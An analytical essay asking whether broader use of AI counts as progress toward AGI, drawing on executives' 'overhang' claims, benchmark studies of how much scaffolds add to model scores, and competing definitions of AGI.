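# Does broad public use of AI count as progress toward AGI?

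## The claim that progress toward AGI depends on use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though researchers disagree about its exact definition. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, names it as a goal. Progress toward AGI has usually meant building systems that can do things earlier systems could not. Since late 2025, executives at some of the largest AI companies have put as much weight on how many people use existing systems and how well they use them. People disagree about whether wider and better use counts as progress toward AGI, and much of the disagreement is about what "progress toward" means.

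On 23 December 2025, OpenAI predicted on the social network X that progress toward AGI in the coming year would depend as much on helping people use AI well as on better frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI wanted to close what it called a "deployment gap" between what models can do and what people do with them. Blockchain.News, in *Closing the AI Capability Overhang* (2025), summarised the post the same day and listed health care, business and daily life as the places where the gap mattered. OpenAI did not predict that AGI would arrive in 2026, but its claim is still a strong one because it gives helping an office get more out of a chatbot the same weight as training a better model.

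Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar case six days later, in a post that GamesRadar's *Microsoft CEO resorts to blogging in defense of AI* dates to 29 December. Nadella wrote that the power of a given model mattered less than "how people choose to apply it to achieve their goals", as quoted in The Daily Star's *Microsoft CEO says to move past AI 'slop' debate*. He called the situation "model overhang". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability*, he meant that trained models have abilities that people will unlock only later, by finding new ways to phrase instructions, by fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on chosen examples) or by finding the right task. He also expected developers to shift their attention in 2026 from single models to systems that coordinate several models, manage memory and access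 rights, and use tools safely.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of products, soon followed with *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, an essay adapted from a plan for the company's staff. Simo wrote that "raw intelligence won't be enough". ChatGPT already had more than 800 million weekly users and a million business customers, and Simo argued that the leader in AI would be the company that turned research into products people found undeniably useful. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* treated the two executives' posts as one industry story, in which the bottleneck is users rather than models. Both companies sell the products that would relieve that bottleneck, which is a reason to treat the claim with some care but hardly shows that it is wrong.

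Simo never mentions AGI in the essay. The stated aim is a "personal super-assistant", and the argument is that people would get more from AI if the products were better. One can accept all of this without accepting OpenAI's further claim, made on 23 December, that progress toward AGI depends on people getting more from AI.

### From a trained model to a changed household

An example makes the vocabulary of this debate easier to follow. Suppose a woman wants to sort out a year of household accounts from twelve bank statements, two credit card files and a drawer of receipts. She wants every payment categorized, a list of forgotten subscriptions, and totals that match the bank's closing balance.

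A trained model is a very large set of numbers, fixed when training ends, that turns text or an image into a response. Given one line of a bank statement, it can suggest that the payment was for groceries. By itself, it cannot open a user's files or keep a ledger over twelve months.

A scaffold, or what some engineers call a harness, is the software around the model that supplies these things. It opens the statements and passes them to the model in portions. It lets the model write and run a small program for the sums, stores the results, and sends back any total that doesn't match so that the model can try again. The model can then do a job it couldn't do before, even though the numbers inside it haven't changed. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show abilities it already has. Scaffolds are one way to do this, as are better instructions and more computing time. Frontier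 capability is therefore what the best existing model can do with suitable tools, instructions and computing time, which may be much more than users see in a bare text box.

The woman is unlikely to build a scaffold herself. Product integration means putting a model into software that people already use, or can use without special skill. For her, this might be a button in her bank's app.

Adoption is the number of people or organisations that use AI at all, so someone who once asked a chatbot for a soup recipe counts as much as someone who uses one for their bookkeeping. Depth of use is how demanding the tasks are. Having a chatbot do a year's bookkeeping is deeper use than asking it how to categorise one unusual payment. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a society. It includes adoption and depth of use, and also how people reorganise work around the technology, as when a bookkeeper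 stops charging for sorting receipts and charges only for advice.

Any of these can improve while the others stand still.

| What improves | What happens | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company puts a newer model behind the same button, and fewer payments land under the wrong heading | The scaffold, the product, the number of users and what they ask for |
| Scaffold | The software starts checking totals against the closing balance | The model and the button |
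| Product | The bank adds the tool to its app, so nobody has to export files by hand | The model and the scaffold |
| Adoption | The neighbour signs up, for recipes | The tool, and the quality of everyone else's accounts |
| Depth of use | The woman hands over a year instead of one payment | The tool and the number of users |
| Organisation of work | The bookkeeper changes what she charges for | The tool, its users and their tasks |

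In practice they often move together, since people make harder requests of a better model. Simo's plan for 2026 covers nearly every row, with models that are better at coding and at producing documents, an assistant with memory and connections to outside services, and deeper adoption of ChatGPT at work. OpenAI's phrase "helping people use AI well" is just as broad and could refer to almost anything below the model. But some rows are closer to capability than others. The neighbour's soup recipe does not raise frontier capability, while a new scaffold may do so by letting the best model do something that no system has done before.

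"Overhang" is loose in the same way. Nadella uses it to mean ability that nobody has yet drawn out of the model, which is a matter of elicitation. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses it to mean the distance between what AI tools can do and how people typically use them, which is closer to depth of use. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it in terms of benefit, as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, used much the same definition after that month's meeting in Davos. Closing one of these gaps need not close the others. The woman could get a flawless set of accounts, the deepest use her bank's app allows, and still save nothing because she had no forgotten subscriptions.

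### What the critics object to

The objection is that wider use does not make a model more capable. If ten million new customers open the bank's app tomorrow, the model's parameters will not change, and the accounts will be no better.

Industry executives draw the same distinction for another purpose. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, believes in the overhang and uses the term, but in an article from Microsoft he also says that confusing technical capability with real-world deployment is one of the biggest mistakes people are making. He is warning those who expect rapid deployment whenever models improve. But if capability and deployment are separate enough that better models don't imply rapid deployment, then a surge of new users doesn't by itself show that models have improved.

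In June 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "frontier capability is only part of the job" and that the bigger task was turning it into tools that people can use (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They compared AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where pumps, refrigeration and light at night gradually changed ordinary life. The comparison makes a good case for caring about access, but it also illustrates the objection that wider use does not itself improve the underlying technology. Connecting a farm to the grid helps the farm without making the generator more efficient, although the farmer's bills may one day help to pay for a better generator.

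Much of what the companies say about use concerns its benefits, and few critics would dispute it. In *Ending the Capability Overhang*, OpenAI argues that "increased capabilities alone do not lead to productivity benefits or economic impact". That is very plausible, but it does not show that use brings AGI closer. Ethan Mollick (2026), who studies the use of AI at the Wharton School, argued in *The Overhang* that the models of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were already enough to transform large sections of the economy and could do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". One of them had turned Zork, a text adventure from 1977, into a three-dimensional game. In his account, human systems and processes lagged behind, and he thinks AI development is still on an exponential curve that people struggle to keep up with. His argument does not depend on the claim that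 faster uptake would bring AGI closer.

### Meaning, evidence and cause

The objection is correct about a fixed model on a given day. But it settles the matter only if AGI is a property of models alone and today's use does not affect later models. People also point to use more loosely, as a sign of progress, without supposing that it contributes to that progress. The claim that use matters to progress toward AGI therefore has three different readings.

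Use might be part of what AGI means. If so, an AI that could sort anyone's accounts would fall short of AGI if nobody used it, and each household that adopted it would bring AGI closer by definition. Many definitions don't include use. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng treats AGI as the ability to do any intellectual task a person can do, whether or not people adopt it. When Altman and Pachocki set out to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", the term sounds more like something a person owns and uses. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Because the mission mentions both AGI and benefiting everyone, it is easy to mistake progress on one for progress on the other. Broad access clearly helps to benefit everyone, but a company can make real progress on that part of the mission without coming any closer to AGI.

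Use might instead be evidence of capability. If a thousand households with different bookkeeping problems all got their accounts to match the bank's balance, that would reveal more about the system than a laboratory test could, though the system would have had the ability already. The number of users is much weaker evidence than what they accomplished, since 800 million people a week might mostly be asking for recipes. Low use is even harder to interpret. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, takes it in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* as a sign that the models lack necessary abilities, whereas Nadella and Simo take it as a sign that people have not caught up. Anyone who believes in a large overhang also has to be careful about treating use as evidence, because the wider the gap between what models can do and what people do with them, the less accurately use measures ability. Successful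 use then shows only the minimum that models can do.

The claim may instead mean that use helps cause later capability. This reading fits OpenAI's prediction best, since "depend" is a causal word. Customers bring in money for computing power, and the problems they run into show developers what to fix. Suppose a user sorting her household accounts with a chatbot moves a payment from "groceries" to "medicine". If the company keeps her correction and trains on it, the next model may be slightly better at the job. If the correction disappears when she closes the app, it helps only her. Altman and Pachocki describe OpenAI's years as a product company in similar terms, as a time of deploying systems, learning from how people used them and making continued progress toward AGI. Yet in the same plan they expect AI doing AI research to become the determining factor in the pace of progress within a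 few years. That is also use of AI, but a few specialists could do it inside a laboratory even if no household ever used a chatbot for its accounts. Anyone making the causal argument therefore has to specify whose use they mean.

An argument for one of these readings does little to support the others. If subscription fees pay for a far better model, use has helped cause progress, but it is no more part of what AGI means than an investor's money is. If everyone agreed to include adoption in the definition, the accounts would not become any more accurate. Mollick notes that, in the weeks before his September essay, an AI apparently solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, though amid controversy. If that result stands, it is strong evidence of capability from a single use, and it requires no rise in adoption.

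The readings also require different kinds of proof. Whether use is part of what AGI means depends on definitions, including whether a company's current definition matches its earlier ones. Using the record of what people do as evidence requires knowing which tasks they attempted and how often the system failed, because a task that nobody tried is not evidence either way. The causal reading requires a traceable path from what users do to what a later model can do. Because OpenAI's prediction is a comparison ("as much as"), it also requires that path to contribute about as much as the same effort spent directly on frontier research.

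## What scaffolds and products add to a model

People always use a trained model through other software, and that software can determine whether a task succeeds. Anyone who treats successful use as evidence of capability, or counts better scaffolds as progress toward AGI, has to know how much of a result comes from the model and how much from everything around it.

### From one answer to an agent

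A trained model answers once and keeps no record of the exchange. A scaffold turns it into an agent by calling it repeatedly. In the household accounts example, the scaffold sends the model the task, the statements and a list of actions it can request, such as running a short program. The model asks to add up the March payments. The scaffold runs the sum, finds the total 18.40 too high, adds that result to the record and sends the whole record back. The model's later answers are better only because its input now includes the discrepancy. It next requests a search for payments of 18.40, which finds a train ticket listed on both a bank statement and a card bill. Without the duplicate, the total matches. The loop ends when the model replies that the job is finished or the budget runs out.

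Engineers call the simplest version of this loop ReAct. METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, describes it in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) as little more than taking an action, seeing the result and repeating. Most other scaffolds add to this loop.

Tools are the actions a model can request, and scaffolds differ in how many they offer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested mini-swe-agent, a scaffold that offers only a command line, and OpenCode, which adds tools for reading, searching and editing files.

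Memory is harder, because a model can take in only so much text at once and the record grows with every step. When the record gets too long, the scaffold can drop the oldest part or have the model summarise it, which engineers call compaction. Many models also write out private reasoning before each reply, which the scaffold must either keep or discard. Without that reasoning, the model can lose track of why it took earlier steps, which makes long tasks harder to complete.

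Sub-agents are extra model calls with narrower instructions. Before every action, Triframe, a scaffold that METR uses, makes one call to suggest a strategy, several to propose actions, and several more to rate the proposals. It then carries out only the best-rated action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has a simple main loop that can start sub-agents to plan or search code.

All this takes computing time, and using more of it can improve results by itself, because a model can reason for longer before each step or make more attempts. But the gains eventually level off. When METR raised the budget for the model Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the result barely changed.

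A test score therefore describes a model in a scaffold, with a budget, on a particular set of tasks. Dan and colleagues report scores by "system", meaning the combination of model, scaffold and reasoning effort, and limit each task to 50 minutes. Their tasks come from real software projects, and they had to repair or discard 480 of the original 731, in many cases because the grading could reject a correct solution.

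### Dividing the credit

Suppose a company replaces both its model and its scaffold, and its score on some test rises from 40% to 80%. It also tries the two mixed combinations. The numbers are invented:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 55% |
| New model | 60% | 80% |

The new scaffold raises the old model's score from 40% to 55%, a gain of 15 points, and switching to the new model then adds 25. In the other order, the new model raises the score from 40% to 60%, and the new scaffold then adds 20. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 5 of the 40 points appear only when the company uses the new model and the new scaffold together. Averaging the two results credits the scaffold with 17.5 points, but that is an accounting convention. A reader who sees only the 40% and the 80% can't work out even the range of 15 to 20 points.

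Real cases can be much messier. In a test called CORE-Bench Hard, an agent gets the code and data behind a published scientific paper, has to make the code run, and answers questions about the results. In December 2025 the Princeton team behind the test's leaderboard described, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, what happened when the researcher Nicholas Carlini swapped the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, for Claude Code:

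| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Going from the older model in CORE-Agent to the newer one in Claude Code raised the score by 27 points. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code lowered the older model's score by 9 points but raised the newer model's by 36. The team guessed that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

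These were single runs on a few dozen tasks, some of them faulty, and the pattern has not held up well. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected the test and reran it with 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 with CORE-Agent and 35 with Claude Code. Its successor, Opus 4.6, did slightly better with CORE-Agent and solved all 39. But GPT-5.4 solved only 20 with CORE-Agent, against 37 with Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold. Part of the reason was that GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image of a chart in 56% of cases in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. Reading a chart works well after the paper's code has run properly, but agents that did it after abandoning the code were right only about half the time.

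The same data show that equal scores can hide different abilities. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and 32 with OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, at least one scaffold solved every task. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the contributions of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable", as the invented table would lead one to expect.

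### Changing only the scaffold

Before today's coding agents existed, Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, that surrounding software can add a lot to what a model can do. In several recent experiments, researchers held a model fixed, changed what surrounded it and measured the difference, which ranged from nothing to most of the scoring scale.

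METR expected some readers to think its simple scaffolds understated what the models can do, because so much work has gone into commercial ones. So it compared the two kinds by "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an agent completes half the time. It ran Opus 4.5 in its own ReAct scaffold and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in its own Triframe scaffold and in Codex. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR says its adaptations of the commercial products were still rough, so they might do moderately better with more refinement.

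Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in three scaffolds each, on 642 software tasks. The share of tasks solved differed between the best and worst scaffold by 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Most combinations of model and scaffold solved more than nine tasks in ten, though, which left little room for a better scaffold to improve the results. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in the mini-swe-agent scaffold and half that in Pi.

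The biggest effects appear on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

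OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize, which owns the test, later found the same thing with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on non-public games, GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 98.6% in one that preserved its reasoning and used compaction. In the standard scaffold, its score fell to 17.5% at the low effort setting. In the scaffold that preserved its reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including none. Much of the extra computing time had apparently gone into redoing reasoning that the standard scaffold had discarded.

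Jason Starace, an independent researcher, tested three scaffolds with five models on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as finding facts online and reading files (*Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, 2026). Before the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not consistently support this. On the harder tasks, Opus 4.7's score varied by 14 points between scaffolds if runs broken by a software bug count as failures, and by 28 if those runs are excluded. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6. The simplest scaffold also used a different web tool from the other two, so some of the gap may come from that tool rather than from how the agent planned its work.

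One well-made general scaffold often seems to work about as well as another. Large gaps tend to appear when a scaffold doesn't provide something the model needs, as with memory in ARC-AGI-3, or leads it to work badly, as CORE-Agent did with GPT-5.4. A scaffold meant for a different job can do similar harm. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a fall from 68% to 34% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved from a programming scaffold to a generalist one.

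Changing only the model produces large gains too. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 inside one programming scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet held fixed, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a spread nearly as large as that gain. Scores with Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and a scaffold of about a hundred lines came within a point of a far more elaborate one. On ARC-AGI-3, the leading models scored 0.5% or less in March 2026 with almost no scaffolding. Astra reached its 62.7% later that year in a similarly bare setup, a rise that no scaffold experiment on a fixed model explains.

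### Eliciting an ability or adding one

Some scaffolds elicit abilities the model already has, and others supply something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes further training that makes behaviour a model could already reach more likely from further training that expands the set of behaviours it can reach. The same distinction works reasonably well for scaffolds. OpenAI's two settings look like pure elicitation, because they only gave GPT-5.6 Sol back its own reasoning and a summary of what it had seen.

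At the other extreme, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had recorded. Any model would get full marks with it, regardless of its ability. Most hand-built scaffolds fall between these extremes. The foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds for three of the public games and then tested them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% with such a scaffold. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold. The model could evidently follow a strategy that people had found, but the strategy did not carry over to the other game.

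In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a much more competent successor to o3, an OpenAI model that learned in training to search the web and use tools while it reasons. Language models are mediocre at chess, but if someone asked this system to play, it would download a chess engine, run it and play better than any human.

All the skill at choosing moves is in the chess engine. The model recognises that an engine would help, finds one and gets it running, which is a real ability that would work equally well for tax tables or train timetables. If the scaffold's maker had instead installed the engine beforehand and sent every chess position straight to it, the score would be the same, but the model would have done almost nothing. A new game with no existing engine would immediately show the difference between the two systems.

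Some models can now write part of their own scaffolding. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added one for combat and another for predicting patrols. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, asked models to write an entire ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, play five games through it and revise it twice. Scores across 27 such attempts ranged from zero to nearly the maximum. When a model writes the scaffold itself, it makes little sense to subtract the scaffold's contribution when measuring the model's ability.

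The line between model and scaffold also moves over time, because developers train models to do what scaffolds used to do. The ARC Prize Foundation gives the example of chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers first wrapped this technique around GPT-3. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and in 2024 released o1, which reasons this way without outside help. The method in *Training with Harnesses* (2026) deliberately transfers abilities in this way, using a scaffold to help produce training material for a model that later runs without it.

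*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) proposes the broader hypothesis that "post-training ate the harness", meaning that training on coding-agent work teaches a model to choose what to try next, recover from a failed step and judge when to stop, which scaffolds once had to manage. The evidence is suggestive. Early versions of DeepSeek V4 did about as well in a plain chat as in a simple coding-agent loop. The final versions, built on comparable base models with much more of this training, did clearly better in the loop. Adding elaborate planners or teams of agents to the loop often made results worse. If the hypothesis is right, gains attributed to the scaffold one year will be attributed to the model the next.

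### Whole systems and trained models

Narayanan and Kapoor say the chess player would "arguably" count as AGI, since many definitions require only that a system outperform people across a wide range of tasks. One argument for judging the whole system is that the whole system does the work. Accountants use calculators and spreadsheets, and nobody considers them less competent for it. Buyers also care about the combination, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends including the scaffold in what is measured whenever the deployed system is the object of interest.

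Others hold that only the trained model should count. The ARC Prize Foundation came close to this view in the spring of 2026. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it wanted to measure the intelligence of the AI rather than "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for its games. It therefore moved scaffold-driven scores from its official leaderboard to a separate one, and commented that better scaffolds have economic value but are not necessarily progress toward AGI. The replayed moves show that the foundation's worry about measuring the designers' intelligence is well founded.

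But the trained model is hard to test alone. Some software has to pass the game to the model and decide what the model remembers, and in 2026 that decision added 36 points to Astra's score. The foundation also concedes that a company might run its own tools behind the service testers use to reach its model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing models in several scaffolds if the aim is to evaluate the model itself, because rankings can change with the scaffold. On a scale where 1 means different scaffolds rank the models alike, it estimates 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 for a set of web-browsing tasks, though with wide uncertainty.

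According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out scaffolds that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can switch on, provided testers report them and their cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores with and without these settings, although it still believes that a future AGI should manage without them. Chollet's distinction seems right for the purpose. A scaffold that its developers fixed before seeing the task, and that helps with many kinds of tasks, is part of a general system, as memory is part of a person. If a scaffold contains the solution, the score reflects its author's ability rather than the system's.

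On that view, better scaffolds can be progress toward AGI even if the model doesn't change. This partly supports the companies' case, but less than it may appear, because one team with one good scaffold can show what the best system can do.

### What product integration changes

Putting the scaffold into a product mostly changes who can use it. The button in the bank's app lets ordinary customers produce the accounts that an expert could already produce by loading exported statements into an agent. It saves the expert an hour but doesn't improve the best accounts anyone can produce.

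Permissions work in much the same way. The bank might let the agent read payments but not cancel a forgotten subscription, in which case its customers would get less from an equally capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability (the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly) from power (the ability to change the environment), which depends on what people allow. In their example, if society refuses to let AI run large experiments on people, no AI can do all of a medical researcher's job, however capable it is.

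A good interface may even be wasted on a test of capability. METR thinks this could be one reason why Claude Code and Codex failed to beat its plain scaffolds, since people mostly use those products interactively and check on the work as it goes. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do a little more if the user wanted, when there was no user. Such an offer is good manners at somebody's desk and useless in an automated test. (Whether the products make programmers more productive is a separate matter, which researchers have measured directly.)

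The price of using an ability determines who can afford it. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, running all the tasks cost $412 with Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent and $87 with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, which also scored higher. Astra's near-perfect run on the ARC-AGI-3 games at maximum effort cost $17,332, an average of about $315 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 a game. The high price doesn't make Astra's ability less real, but hardly anyone would pay $315 a game for it. Where money is the limit, lower running costs can also improve the best result by allowing more attempts, but money limits well-funded laboratories less than households.

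Scaffolding and product work overlap most in improving reliability. Narayanan, Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl argue in an essay quoted by Willison (2024) that a system may have an ability and still fail too often to be left unsupervised, like a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. An agent that balances the books correctly for eight households out of ten has the ability, but the other two households need to know that their books are wrong, and agents are poor at identifying their own failures. In repeated runs by Nadgir and colleagues, agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence identified the failures no better than chance. For bookkeeping, a product that checks every total against the bank's closing balance would solve much of this problem. People who cannot audit the results themselves could then use the agent, though its best result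 might not improve.

Product work sometimes advances the capabilities of the best AI systems, usually by adding a better scaffold. ChatGPT and Codex already used the two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzle games before OpenAI tried them there. For a time, people using those products had a better scaffold than the official test did.

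## Which definitions of AGI let adoption count

Whether growth in the number of users is itself progress toward AGI depends on what AGI means. In a 2026 essay, AI policy researcher Helen Toner called AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The differences between these ideas hardly mattered while AI was far from all of them. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others, so anyone measuring progress has to pick one.

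In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds. Some concern a system's impact on the world, some its internal workings, and most its behaviour in controlled settings. More users add to a system's impact, but it is much less obvious how they could change its internal workings or its test performance.

Two imaginary systems help show how the definitions differ. The locked-up system can do any job better than the people who now do it, using a robot for physical work, but its makers keep it in a laboratory and only test it. The everyday chatbot is about as good as an unskilled person at most things, and everyone on Earth uses it daily for tasks such as drafting emails and deciding what to have for dinner.

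### Impact on the world

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Narayanan and Kapoor think this could be a very useful definition, because AI that met it would certainly matter. But they object that it describes the state of the world rather than an AI system. Whether AI outperforms people at most work depends at least as much on the inventions that surround it and how far organisations choose to rely on it as on the AI itself. They therefore consider it a category error to look for the answer in a laboratory.

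If the Charter's definition requires a system to actually do economically valuable work, a capable system that is kept locked up is not AGI. It would become AGI as employers put it to work, so adoption would be part of the achievement. But adoption would count only once a system is good enough. An everyday chatbot would not become AGI however many people used it, because it does most work worse than the people who do it for a living.

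"Outperform" can describe what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, reads OpenAI's Charter in this sense, as being about systems "capable of performing" most economically valuable work. Other parts of the Charter support this reading. OpenAI promises to use any influence over "AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, which implies that AGI exists before it is deployed. It also predicts that AI will have "broad societal impact before AGI", so in 2018 it evidently didn't think broad impact was enough to qualify as AGI. On another page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work.

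The ability reading fits the text better, and under it the locked-up system is already AGI. But another of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections still applies. They doubt that anyone could establish such an ability without widespread use, because no laboratory can imitate the complexity of real jobs. Use would then be evidence of AGI rather than part of its definition, and the makers of the locked-up system might have built AGI without being able to tell.

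Oddly, on either reading of the Charter's test, wider use can also move AI further from AGI even if the AI itself doesn't change. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when AI takes over a task, the task becomes cheaper and therefore less valuable, and people move on to other work. Suppose a bookkeeper charges $60 for sorting receipts and $40 for advice, and AI is better only at the sorting. Measured by value, AI outperforms the bookkeeper at 60% of the job. Then everybody adopts it, and the price of sorting falls to $6. The job is now worth $46, and AI is better at only 13% of it. Fixing the list of tasks and their prices at some date would solve the problem, but the Charter doesn't specify a date.

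Nadella has proposed a benchmark that depends far more directly on use. In a February 2025 interview, which Patel published as *Satya Nadella*, he called AGI milestones that companies claim for themselves "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%", and he expected the big winners to be the industries that use AI, not the technology companies. He was proposing a replacement for AGI, not a definition of it, but people who share his view could easily treat the two as the same.

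The locked-up system fails Nadella's test because it adds nothing to anyone's output. The everyday chatbot might pass for a while, but a tool that never improves can raise output only so far. If universal use of the chatbot raised world output by 5% over five years, it would add about one percentage point a year to growth during that time and nothing afterwards. Growth of 10% a year would have to come from AI that kept improving, or from people who kept finding new uses for it.

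A profit target is easier to reach through popularity. METR notes that some definitions of AGI concern economic effects rather than capabilities, and gives the example of $100 billion in profits, a figure from OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. With about eight billion users, the everyday chatbot would reach that total with an average profit of $12.50 per user. Under this definition, a mediocre product would count as AGI because many people paid for it.

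Patel's own definition tests ability, although it sounds like one about impact. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes AGI as "being able to completely automate 95% of knowledge work jobs", so the locked-up system qualifies and the everyday chatbot doesn't. Patel still treats use as a check on his definitions. He would once have been certain that a model as good as Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. Since AI companies don't earn the trillions such a model should bring in, he concludes that his earlier idea of AGI was too narrow.

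### Internal workings

Some definitions concern what goes on inside a system. According to *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the term AGI first appeared in a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Gubrud also required them to be "usable" wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence, a much weaker condition than being in use. Toner lists a later definition, from Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, that requires a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions".

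Adoption can't count under definitions that require a humanlike mind, because gaining subscribers doesn't give a program one. A system that can do every job but is kept from the public doesn't automatically qualify either, because its methods might be quite unlike human thought. Narayanan and Kapoor set these definitions aside, partly because internal workings are hard to observe. The Turing test uses conversation as evidence of them, but people have built systems that pass such tests without anything humanlike inside.

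### Behaviour in tests

Most definitions concern what a system can do when someone tests it. The most abstract version appears in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which treats AI progress as a rise in a score that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the AI system, μ is a task environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the system's expected reward in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but the formula defines it precisely and has no term for the number of users. *From AGI to ASI* distinguishes this kind of progress from technological progress, which includes turning breakthroughs into widely available products, and from the progress of society. OpenAI's December 2025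 prediction is easy to accept as a statement about technological progress.

To classify AI systems in a practical way, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine definitions of AGI and then rated systems by performance and by generality, meaning the range of tasks a system can do. A chess program, for example, can be superhuman and still narrow. An "Emerging" system matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached "Competent AGI", which they thought came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

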